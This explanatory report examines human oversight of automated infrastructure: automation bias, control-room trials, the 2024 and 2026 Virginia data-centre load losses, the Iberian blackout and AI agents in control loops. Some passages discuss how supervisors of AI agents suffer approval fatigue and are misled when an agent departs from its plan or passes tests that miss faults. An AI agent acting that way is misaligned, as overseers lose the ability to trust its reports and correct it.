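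Machines fail much less often at work than in experiments, where researchers have to produce a failure within an hour or two. Laboratory studies therefore probably underestimate how far supervisors' attention drifts over months of trouble-free operation.

### Wrong advice accepted, good advice ignored

Even an attentive supervisor may fail to correct a machine because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this bias leads people to miss problems the machine does not flag and to act on bad advice. The report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. Effort could matter a great deal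 in a control room, where an operator may be able to accept a recommendation with one click but may have to work out an alternative to reject it.

Automation bias does not always dominate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical specialists using AI in pathology, found clear automation bias at a rate of about 7 percent, counting errors that the specialists would probably not have made without the AI. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to tell. It did seem to make them more severe, as people in a hurry moved closer to the AI's wrong answer.

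Other professionals make too little use of automated advice. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that the more complex an emergency was, the less ambulance dispatchers used a system that assigns vehicles. This makes sense if the software is weakest in unusual cases. But agencies often buy such systems to help with complicated events, and these dispatchers used theirs mainly for simpler ones, where they needed the least help.

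Germany's rail infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, is taking a similar risk. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot in which software recommends how to resolve conflicts between trains, particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts at once. A dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation, then phones the signaler who operates the switches and signals. The company wants to replace the call with a digital workflow by the end of 2027, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. That will save time, but the call also gives the signaler a chance to question a bad decision.

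### Trials in the control room

The best documented recent trial in a power grid took place at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage network. Its GridOptions tool forecasts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to relieve them, but operators make every decision. The tool shows operators evidence for and against several options, which its developers hope will keep them from automatically accepting or dismissing its advice.

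*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, the others asked questions, and nobody failed a task. Their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100. Three then did less structured exercises and rated their workload at practically zero.

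These are good results for ease of use. But as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice, so it couldn't measure whether operators would catch a mistake. Some operators skipped the last step, which was to look at the drawing of the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. An experienced operator can usually skip this step safely, but a wrong switch would be visible in the drawing.

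*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the same idea of presenting evidence for and against options. People made little use of the evidence, and their decisions did not improve significantly. The idea may still work at TenneT, because grid operators have more knowledge to help them weigh evidence than participants in a general experiment.

AI4REALNET, the EU project that funded the TenneT study, also covers railways and air traffic control. By September 2025 it had defined 62 measures and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI in these fields, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The scenarios include simulated failures and cyberattacks, but the project's report for that period gives no results from trials with operators.

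Hardly any operators at Swissgrid, Switzerland's grid company, used its software's advice on when to activate control energy, the reserve power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that operators were skeptical of the tool and found it time-consuming. The company brought in interns to help them use it more. Between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an autopilot that activates control energy by itself, while operators regularly check the results.

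Swissgrid describes the change as a success, and it may well be one. But neither the operators' earlier reluctance nor the software's present acceptance shows how often it makes errors. Steiner, who works for the company, gives no figures for how often operators disagreed with the advice, how often they were right, or how often they now correct the autopilot.

A trial on Chicago's buses shows why such figures need care. The trial, reported in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025), gave supervisors recommendations for holding buses back to even out the gaps between them. Service became more reliable on the pilot routes, but some drivers did not follow the instructions, which was related to their seniority and to a habit of keeping to the timetable. In a log, those refusals would look like people correcting a machine,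 although the drivers were mostly pursuing a different goal.

Supervisors can check a recommendation more easily when the method behind it is simple. The Chicago system's simpler method held a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap ahead. If a bus is 4 minutes behind the one in front and 10 minutes ahead of the next, it waits 3 minutes, which makes both gaps 7. A supervisor can do that calculation at the curb. The trial's main method was a neural network that also took account of the passengers on board, the number boarding and the position along the route. It might find a better answer, but a supervisor would have a hard time seeing when it was wrong. Bainbridge had warned that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use a method they can follow, even where that is less efficient.

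### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI agents for office work and programming have to check the agents' work many times an hour, and many agents ask permission before certain steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. It also cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

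Data from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, are less discouraging. The company reported in early 2026 that new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had apparently replaced routine approval with watching the agent and intervening. It is unknown whether they interrupted at the right moments, and programmers can usually undo a mistake more easily than sewer operators can.

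Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue on philosophical grounds that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of delegating to an agent. They propose that people instead set the agent's rules and limits beforehand, specify when it must ask for help, and inspect its records afterward. People would keep control of goals and later review, but intervention would depend on the agent recognizing that it needs help, so it would not alert a supervisor to an error it failed to recognize.

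### Green's objection

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on research of this kind, Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green also argued that such policies can do harm by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency that might have had to reject an unreliable algorithm can adopt it by promising that a person will catch the mistakes, and can later blame that person for missing one.

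Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead. The TenneT study would not meet that standard yet, because no operator in it had to detect bad advice. Waymo's remote assistance would not meet it either as long as the company keeps its intervention rates confidential.

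The argument has less force for some city systems than for the algorithms Green mainly had in mind, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who relies on a wrong prediction may never find out, whereas a grid operator can see within minutes that a line is still overloaded. The argument is stronger where nothing on the operator's screen reveals the error, as with the traffic signal that counts vehicles instead of people. A pedestrian at the crossing may be the only person who knows that the signal works badly for someone. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related criticism that debates about oversight concentrate on the person using the system and neglect whether the people it affects can understand and challenge its decisions.

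### Can training and design help?

Defenders of human oversight reply that people are poor at detecting errors because organizations prepare them badly, and there is some evidence for this. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI. But military academies select their students carefully, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training.

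Experience with a particular machine may matter more than general training. A meta-analysis of 74 studies found that people working with AI did no better, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined those studies and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Real operators often get such feedback, so the studies may underestimate them. The re-analysis can't prove that feedback would have changed the results, because that would require experiments that give feedback to only some participants.

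Displays can also help supervisors catch errors. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made participants think before using an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide first or wait for the suggestion to appear. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion at once with an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, and an operator under pressure might well ask for the delay to be removed.

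Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Limiting workload therefore means taking some tasks away from the supervisor, which costs money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and training them to recognize fatigue, but these proposals have had little direct testing on people who oversee agents.

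To counter the loss of skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies instead of fixed responses. She advised against making the real computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

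### Chatsworth

A person working without automation is not necessarily safer. On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the Metrolink engineer had failed to respond to the signal because he was distracted by text messages, the last of which he sent 22 seconds before the collision.

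The board named the lack of positive train control as a contributing factor because the system would have stopped the train before the collision. Congress made the technology mandatory on many American railways the month after the collision. Metrolink now also uses it to brake trains for earthquakes.

Under positive train control, the engineer drives and the system monitors, which reverses the roles that worried Bainbridge. The engineer stays in practice, and the system's monitoring does not lapse after half an hour as a person's can. This works only for errors that designers can define in advance, such as passing a red signal.

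### When does a watching person add protection?

A reviewer can catch a machine's errors and can also spoil its correct actions. Let e be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

If a machine is wrong once in 100 actions and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if they spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct actions. If a better machine is wrong once in 10,000 actions and the reviewer still catches half of its errors, the limit is about one in 20,000. As the machine improves, the reviewer therefore has to make fewer mistakes to be useful, but also gets less practice.

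But counting both kinds of error equally is often wrong. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a needless intervention, the left side becomes k × e × c. With k at 1,000, even the reviewer of the better machine can intervene needlessly in almost one case in 20 and still reduce the total harm. A metro controller who needlessly holds a train because a passenger might be caught in the door delays everyone by a minute or two. So a person who can stop the machine safely and with little disruption can be worth having even if most interventions are mistaken. That is not possible with a robotaxi in a live traffic lane or a storm barrier as a surge approaches.

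If c in the formula is close to zero, the reviewer's role is nominal, however serious the possible harm. An operator is too slow to correct a protective relay. Someone who has hours to act but sees only the machine's data is also unlikely to correct an error, because a faulty sensor will give both the same wrong reading. Staff watching sewer valves are more likely to succeed if they have an independent level gauge, enough time to send a command and recent practice in running the valves by hand.

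Few operators of city systems appear to have published c or f. They could measure both in a simulator by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and recording how staff respond to each. Without such a test, a utility that keeps someone at the screen knows what the post costs but not how many errors that person would catch.

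## What happens when automated systems act on each other?

Automated systems can cause trouble together even when none of them makes a mistake, but supervisors usually look for mistakes made by a single machine. On July 10, 2024, the automatic controls on a power line in northern Virginia and the backup systems of nearby data centers reacted to each other. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, and its operators had not expected it.

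### Six faults in 82 seconds

NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the incident. According to its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the incident began at about 7 p.m., when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. An arrester normally diverts surges into the ground, but this one left a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line, and automatic switches then tried to reconnect it.

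Engineers had set the switches to try to reconnect the line three times from each end. Both ends made their first attempt at the same moment and the later ones separately, so the line faulted six times in all. Each fault lowered the voltage in the surrounding area.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 66 ms |
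| 3 | 15.9 | End A, second attempt | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | End B, second attempt | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | End A, third attempt | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | End B, third attempt | 59 ms |

The relays cleared every fault correctly. The voltage dipped six times, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, for a total of only about a third of a second.

Data centers use uninterruptible power supplies to keep their computers running through such dips. Many of these supplies switch to a battery instantly and return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel until a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch them back by hand. Some data centers also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them.

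At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection sequence and the data centers' counters.

Nobody lost power, and the data centers kept working. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, so operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, but NERC warned that a larger loss might be harder to absorb.

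### Two sensible rules

Reconnecting a line automatically makes sense because many faults are brief. Counting dips also makes sense, presumably because several in a row suggest an unstable supply, and the batteries are only meant to last until a generator starts. But repeated attempts to reconnect a line with a permanent fault produce the same series of dips that the counter is designed to detect.

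A change on either side would have prevented most of the loss. If the line had made its second attempts 61 and 66 seconds after the first fault, and its third attempts at 122 and 127 seconds, no one-minute period would have contained more than two dips. The data centers could instead have set their counters to five, since the worst minute contained four dips. Counting the first two dips as one, because they came half a second apart, would only have delayed the transfer until the fourth dip.

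Both changes have a drawback. If a line waits longer, its customers are without power for longer after a harmless fault, unless another line supplies them. If a data center tolerates more dips, its computers are at greater risk. Engineers could have weighed these drawbacks against each other only if they had known both settings.

In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia argues that the two protection schemes had never been coordinated, though no individual setting was wrong. He designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services but writes in his own name. He wants data centers to give up counters that keep a site off the grid for hours, and utilities to publish their reconnection sequences so that data centers can adapt their counters to them.

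Savalia also explains why data centers were slow to recognize the problem. When a site moves to backup power without losing any computing, its log records a success. The utility's records showed six faults, all cleared correctly. An engineer reviewing either set of records alone would have concluded that the equipment had worked. NERC identified the cause by combining grid measurements with the data center owners' descriptions of their controls.

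### The second wave in 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure disabled another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., reports that data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power at once. Dominion, the local utility, had again cleared the fault properly.

The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, because lightly loaded power lines push voltage up and capacitor banks that had been supporting heavy demand push it up further. A second group of data centers, with a demand of 1,099 megawatts, then disconnected in response to the high voltage.

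The two drops add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800. PJM measured demand across the whole region falling from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton's (2026) presentation to grid operators. PJM does not explain the difference. Some sites may have returned to the grid before others left, or demand elsewhere may have risen in the meantime.

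The frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, an increase about twice that of 2024. PJM's control center ordered power stations to generate less and used other equipment to lower the voltage. The imbalance between supply and demand returned to within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. Operators could therefore contain the effects, although both groups of data centers had disconnected before anyone could have stopped them.

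Savalia considers this the same type of failure as in 2024, but the two would have needed different remedies. In 2026, the first 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected after a single fault, so a counter that trips after three dips probably didn't cause this. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centers were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Removing the counters would have prevented most of the loss in 2024. Preventing the 2026 loss would have required data centers to stay connected through one dip and the high voltage that followed.

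A simple calculation shows how such a chain can either die out or run away. The second wave was 1,099/2,970, or 0.37, times the size of the first. If each wave of size A sets off another that is r times as large, the total loss is

A + rA + r²A + … = A/(1 − r), for r below 1.

If the first wave disconnects 2,970 megawatts and each later wave is 0.37 times the size of the one before, the total would approach 4,700 megawatts. PJM reports only two waves, so the actual chain stopped before reaching that total. If the ratio is 1 or more, the waves do not shrink, and the chain continues until nothing is left to disconnect or something else stops it.

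In reality r changes from moment to moment, depending on how close the voltage is to the devices' limits and how many devices share the same limit. According to Savalia, the industry copied its designs from one campus to the next. That makes each site easier to build and maintain, but many sites may then disconnect at the same voltage.

### Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, a chain of disconnections did grow out of control and blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Mostly generators disconnected in Spain, whereas in Virginia it had been customers' equipment, but in both cases each disconnection raised the voltage and led to more.

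An expert panel led by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructed the sequence of events. Separating what operators did from what machines did is useful.

| Time | What happened | Manual or automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes. Operators connect more lines, cut exports to France and change the control mode of a direct-current link | Manual response |
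| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs, and some small generators drop out | Mostly automatic |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing about 355 megawatts of generation | Automatic |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | More solar and wind plants disconnect, and the total loss passes 2,000 megawatts | Automatic |
| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Relays cut off customers, and the lines to France open | Automatic |
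| 12:33:24 | Both countries' grids have collapsed | |

The plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that builds up electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, so when high voltage made a plant disconnect, the voltage rose further and the grid also lost the power the plant had been supplying.

Long before that day, people had set two rules that limited how Spain's grid could respond to rising voltage. One had many wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they could not respond when it began to climb. The other allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while much of continental Europe stops at 420. This left little room between a voltage the operator considered acceptable and one at which plants would disconnect to protect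 themselves.

The operators' own measures also contributed. Connecting more lines and cutting exports helped to calm the oscillations, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The operators were using recognized methods against a real danger, so it would be unfair to say they caused the blackout. But human intervention is part of the system too, and an operator who responds correctly to one problem can move the grid closer to another.

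Operators could lower the voltage by switching on reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but in Spain they had to do this by hand. They had about half an hour from the first oscillation, but nobody knew then that generators would start to disconnect one after another. Once the transformer near Granada disconnected, they had only 27 seconds before the collapse.

The last automatic defense had the same problem. As generation disappeared, the frequency fell and relays cut off customers. Engineers had set those relays for a different kind of emergency, a shortage of generation, in which cutting off customers is the right response. But here high voltage was driving the generators off the grid, and disconnecting customers also raises the voltage.

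### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions and are tightly coupled. Interactions are complex when parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and a system is tightly coupled when one event follows another quickly, with little slack in between. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

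The 2024 Virginia event supports the second half of that argument. The reconnecting switches and the dip counters were both safety devices. Batteries protect a data center's computers from dips in the grid's supply, but they also couple the grid more tightly to the data centers, because a brief dip can now remove a gigawatt of demand. It is harder to argue that this accident was inevitable, because it depended on two settings that engineers could have compared in an afternoon.

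Failures can also spread between different kinds of network. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modeled two networks that depend on each other, as power stations and communications equipment do. Each node in one network fails if its partner in the other does. In a single random network whose nodes have k links on average, a large connected part survives if more than 1/k of the nodes escape the initial failure. For a pair of dependent networks, the threshold is about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose nearly 75 percent of its nodes at random before it breaks up, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 percent.

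The model omits how electricity actually flows and anything that slows a failure down, such as a telephone exchange's batteries. Mert Korkali and colleagues used a more realistic model in 2017 and found that connecting a grid to a communications network can reduce the risk, because communications also help operators control the grid. The danger of a connection depends on what passes through it and how quickly.

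The Virginia and Iberian events took place on regional grids, but the Iberian one affected cities immediately, as Madrid's metro stopped and its traffic signals went dark. The effects of the San Francisco blackout also spread from a substation to traffic signals and then to robotaxis.

On August 9, 2019, the day relays cut off about a million customers in Great Britain, the grid frequency fell below 49 hertz and dozens of Siemens trains in and around London shut themselves down. Drivers could restart some of them, but those with newer software stayed locked until a technician came with a laptop. Passengers waited for hours, even though the tracks still had power. The lock worked much like Virginia's dip counters, in that a disturbance lasting minutes put a machine into a state that only a person on site could end.

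### A railway crossing in Illinois

Two automatic systems on the same street can also interact badly. In Fox River Grove, a suburb of Chicago, a road crosses a railway a few meters before a junction with traffic lights. A vehicle waiting at the red light can end up standing on the tracks, so the crossing's equipment is connected to the traffic lights. When a train approaches, the equipment triggers a green light for vehicles near the tracks so that they can drive clear.

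On October 25, 1995, a school bus stopped at a traffic light with its rear end over railroad tracks. The crossing equipment detected a train and sent a signal to the traffic light, which began to change. The bus got a green light only a few seconds before the train hit it, and seven students died.

The two systems belonged to different organizations, and each had its own timing. A railway has to give road users a minimum warning, which in the United States is 20 seconds. A traffic signal can't turn green for one road at once, because it first has to let pedestrians finish crossing and then stop the traffic on the other road. The time left for a vehicle to clear the tracks is

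time to clear = railway warning − time the signal needs to change.

As an illustration, if a crossing gives 20 seconds' warning of a train and the traffic signal needs 17 seconds to turn green for a bus on the tracks, the bus has 3 seconds to start moving and get clear. The warning meets the legal minimum and the signal treats pedestrians safely, so neither the railway engineer nor the traffic engineer would see the danger without comparing the two times.

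The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the state's transport department had not recognized that the green light came too late. It also blamed the department for overlooking how little room there was between the tracks and the junction, and the school district for failing to identify the hazard on the route. Federal railway officials later urged railways and road agencies to inspect such connections together.

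This accident was far smaller than a regional blackout, but it shows the loss of oversight more clearly. No one had time to approve the signal change. Only the bus driver could still intervene, and the driver did not know that a train was seconds away. The decision that mattered was how to set the timing, which two organizations could have checked together on any ordinary day.

### Which task of oversight failed?

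People could not have approved each action in Virginia, because a power supply has to take over within milliseconds, and even the third voltage dip came only 16 seconds after the first. Even if staff at each data center had been asked to approve the transfer, they would probably have agreed, because it was the right decision from inside the building.

PJM's operators intervened only after the event, but they restored the balance in nine minutes because enough power stations could reduce their output. NERC says people also matter when customers return to the grid. If a large block of demand comes back all at once, it disturbs the grid a second time. In data centers with counters or diesel flywheel systems, the site's own staff approve the reconnection, but they can't see the state of the grid. NERC therefore wants operating agreements to limit how quickly large customers reconnect.

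Later review also succeeded in finding the cause. NERC published its findings on January 8, 2025, and recommended that grid companies account for data centers when setting reconnection sequences. On February 17, about 1,500 megawatts left the grid in the same area. The loss in July 2026 was two and a half times as large. NERC had understood the problem but could not make data centers change their settings.

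The main failure was in goal-setting. Each owner chose limits for its own equipment, and nobody was required to examine the combined effect of those limits. The settings were in place before the fault, so engineers had plenty of time to check them together.

Checking every combination would be impractical in a large region, though. 200 data centers would form 19,900 pairs (n(n − 1)/2 for n sites), even before counting the power lines. A common rule that every site must stay connected through a specified range of disturbances would reduce the work to 200 checks, one per site. The grid operator would then have to keep ordinary faults within that range.

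Engineers call this ability ride-through. A requirement typically states how far the voltage may fall or rise, and for how long, before a site is allowed to disconnect. It also has to cover repeated dips. A rule that covered only single dips might not have stopped the counters from disconnecting sites in 2024, because a site can ride through one dip and still disconnect at the third.

### Rules for data centers

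Until now, American data centers have mostly been free to choose these settings themselves. NERC's mandatory standards apply to companies that it registers, such as owners of power stations and transmission lines, and it does not register data centers. PJM (2026) quotes a federal order of June 18, 2026, in which the regulator objected that PJM's terms of service specified neither ride-through nor how fast a large customer may change its demand.

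The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards and can then enforce them. On July 16, six days before the largest event, it ordered NERC to write standards for what it calls computational loads, which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) set deadlines of December 31 for the first standards and the criteria for registering the companies involved, and March 1, 2027, for a plan for the next phase. NERC was already working on such standards, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give.

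The first phase deals mainly with information. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes the August drafts. Data center owners would have to tell grid planners when their equipment disconnects, which disturbances it can ride through and how it recovers. Planners would have to study each new site before it connects. Owners would also have to install recorders, follow the grid operator's instructions and set up a process for choosing protection settings. With this data, engineers could have found the 2024 interaction before it happened. But the drafts do not set a minimum for ride-through, and a planner who found a dangerous combination might still have to persuade someone to change it.

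Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed their final vote at NERC in October. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted a proposal to FERC in November. NERC therefore filed ahead of the deadline.

PJM (2026) goes further by proposing limits. Before they could connect, new data centers of 50 megawatts or more would have to prove that they can ride through specified changes in voltage and frequency. Existing ones would have a year to comply.

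| Rules | Stage in early December 2026 | Minimum ride-through |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since August 1 | Yes |
| NERC, first phase | Filed with FERC in November | No |
| PJM | Filed on November 16, proposed to start on January 16, 2027 | Yes |
| NERC, next phase | Expected in 2027 | Yes |

PJM says its requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had met them. That is plausible, because the first wave followed an ordinary fault and set off the second. The requirements are also urgent, because PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of such large sites and forecasts up to 30 more by 2030. If the same share disconnected when there were 40 gigawatts of these sites, the loss would be around 15 gigawatts. This is a rough estimate, since new sites may have better equipment and smaller ones may have contributed to the July total.

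Data center owners have reasonable objections to a single deadline. Savalia's commentary in POWER Magazine explains that some sites need only new settings, but others need changes to a supplier's software or a redesign that takes years. Some existing equipment cannot ride through these disturbances. A one-year deadline would therefore be easy for some owners to meet and impossible for others. But switching to batteries costs a data center almost nothing, while a failed rack of computers is expensive, so without a rule an owner has little reason to accept extra risk to help the grid.

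A similar problem arose when many solar and wind plants disconnected during minor faults because of how their owners had set their electronics. The grid operator PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for these plants in 2019, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually followed.

Until data centers document what their equipment can do, planners have to guess. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, tells planners to assume, when in doubt, that a site disconnects if the voltage drops below 75 percent for 20 milliseconds and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. Under that assumption, the first dip in 2024 would have disconnected every data center exposed to it, but most of the demand that was eventually lost stayed connected until the third dip. The assumption looks too pessimistic for that evening but less so for July 2026, when one fault was enough to disconnect data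 centers. Savalia considers the default deliberately harsh, which gives owners a reason to disclose their real settings.

The size threshold leaves another gap. NERC would register only sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Savalia describes draft criteria that started at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, which would have covered many more operators. The higher threshold spares smaller companies a great deal of paperwork, but the risk to the grid depends on how much demand disconnects at once. Twenty sites of 40 megawatts with identical settings could remove 800 megawatts without any of them having to register.

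A further standard might address this directly. Meier reports that a NERC working group plans to propose that planners study what happens when clusters of data centers disconnect and reconnect together. As of August, it was uncertain when work on that standard would begin.

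## What changes when AI agents join the control loops?

In northern Virginia, engineers could have compared the power line's reconnection times with the data centers' counters long before the fault, because both were fixed settings. With an AI agent, engineers have less to compare in advance, because the agent works out its steps after receiving an instruction and may choose different steps the next time. Engineers can't check the plan until the agent has made it, and by then the agent may already be carrying it out.

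Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) distinguish agentic AI from software that performs specific tasks on set instructions. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, they describe agentic AI as planning and taking several steps towards a complex goal with little or no human input. Most such agents now use a large language model, a program that can read and write ordinary language after being trained on vast amounts of text. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers connect the model to sensor data, a memory of past events and other software in cities, so that it can change a signal or a database as well as answer questions.

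Controllers that learn existed before language models. From about 2015, researchers trained traffic-signal programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a score for the result. The programs learned which action to choose, but people still defined the score and the list of possible actions. A language-model agent is not limited to a fixed list of actions, and people may give it a goal written as a sentence instead of a score.

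### One instruction, two machines

Suppose heavy rain is forecast, and a duty manager wants to keep a road underpass from flooding tonight. The underpass drains into a chamber with a pump that moves 3 cubic meters a minute. The chamber has room for another 50 cubic meters above the level at which the pump starts.

A conventional controller cannot use the manager's sentence. It starts the pump at one water level, stops it at another and raises an alarm at a third, and the manager can only change those levels. If the storm brings 5 cubic meters a minute for 40 minutes, water arrives 2 cubic meters a minute faster than the pump removes it. The excess reaches 80 cubic meters, and the last 30 end up on the road.

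An agent can start from the manager's sentence and work out steps the manager didn't mention. It might look up the forecast, estimate the inflow and calculate that the chamber is 30 cubic meters too small. If it lowered the pump's start level enough to free that much space before the rain, the road would barely stay dry. The agent might also search the maintenance records for faults in the pump, email a contractor to ask for a mobile one, and hand a second agent the question of whether to divert traffic.

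The sentence is also less specific than a setpoint. "Tonight" could end at midnight or at dawn. Closing the road would protect drivers but would not keep the water out. Blocking the drains uphill would keep the underpass dry but flood the next street. A person who knows the area would rule that out, and a good language model probably would too, since it has learned common sense from text. This is an advantage over the pump controller, which cannot take the next street into account. But the manager can check three water levels in a minute and has no comparable way to check an agent's common sense.

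| | Conventional controller | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | Setpoints or weights | An instruction in words |
| Possible actions | A fixed list | Whatever its tools and permissions allow |
| Check beforehand | Read and test the settings | Test examples; restrict the permissions |
| Same situation again | Same action, if the settings are unchanged | Possibly different steps |
| Later review | Measurements and commands | Also the documents it read, the tools it used and the work it passed on |

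### Keeping the agent away from the pump

Some engineers want the agent to interpret instructions and a separate program to run the equipment. In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue for this split in a drinking-water network because a language model may propose actions that are physically impossible or break a safety limit, often finds only mediocre solutions to optimization problems, and can take too long to answer.

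In one design for water networks, a language model reads event schedules, weather reports and staff instructions, such as a request for more pressure in an area where firefighters need it. It turns these into targets for the next few hours. It estimates demand on a five-level scale, from very low to very high, rather than in liters, because language models handle exact quantities poorly. A second program, trained on simulated operation, then uses the targets and current measurements to set the pumps and valves.

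Wen and colleagues tested the design on a standard computer model of a water network with 97 nodes. The programs aimed for a pressure of 60 pounds per square inch (psi), and anything below 20 or above 100 counted as a violation.

| Controller | Pressure too high | Pressure too low | Energy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 93.5% | 3.1% | 30.0 MWh |
| Learned program alone | 19.6% | 17.7% | 3.0 MWh |
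| Learned program with agent's six-hour forecast | 7.6% | 15.0% | 0.85 MWh |

Adding the agent cut energy use by 71 percent compared with the learned program alone, and it reduced both kinds of violation. The comparison with the simple rules is less useful, because a utility whose pressure was too high that often would have adjusted them. Yet the rules had by far the fewest low-pressure violations. Low pressure leaves upper floors and fire hydrants short of water, so no utility could accept a low-pressure violation rate of 15 percent.

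These violations were possible because the program lost points for breaking the limits during training, but nothing prevented it from breaking them. Google's cooling system, by contrast, has a local controller that checks every command against its own limits. Splitting the work also doesn't protect against a wrong target. If the agent misses that a stadium concert has been canceled, the second program will still prepare the network for the crowd.

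The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably read a city's notices better. But the agent learned what high and low demand look like from example events written by a language model, and real notices are messier.

### Simulation, advice and direct control

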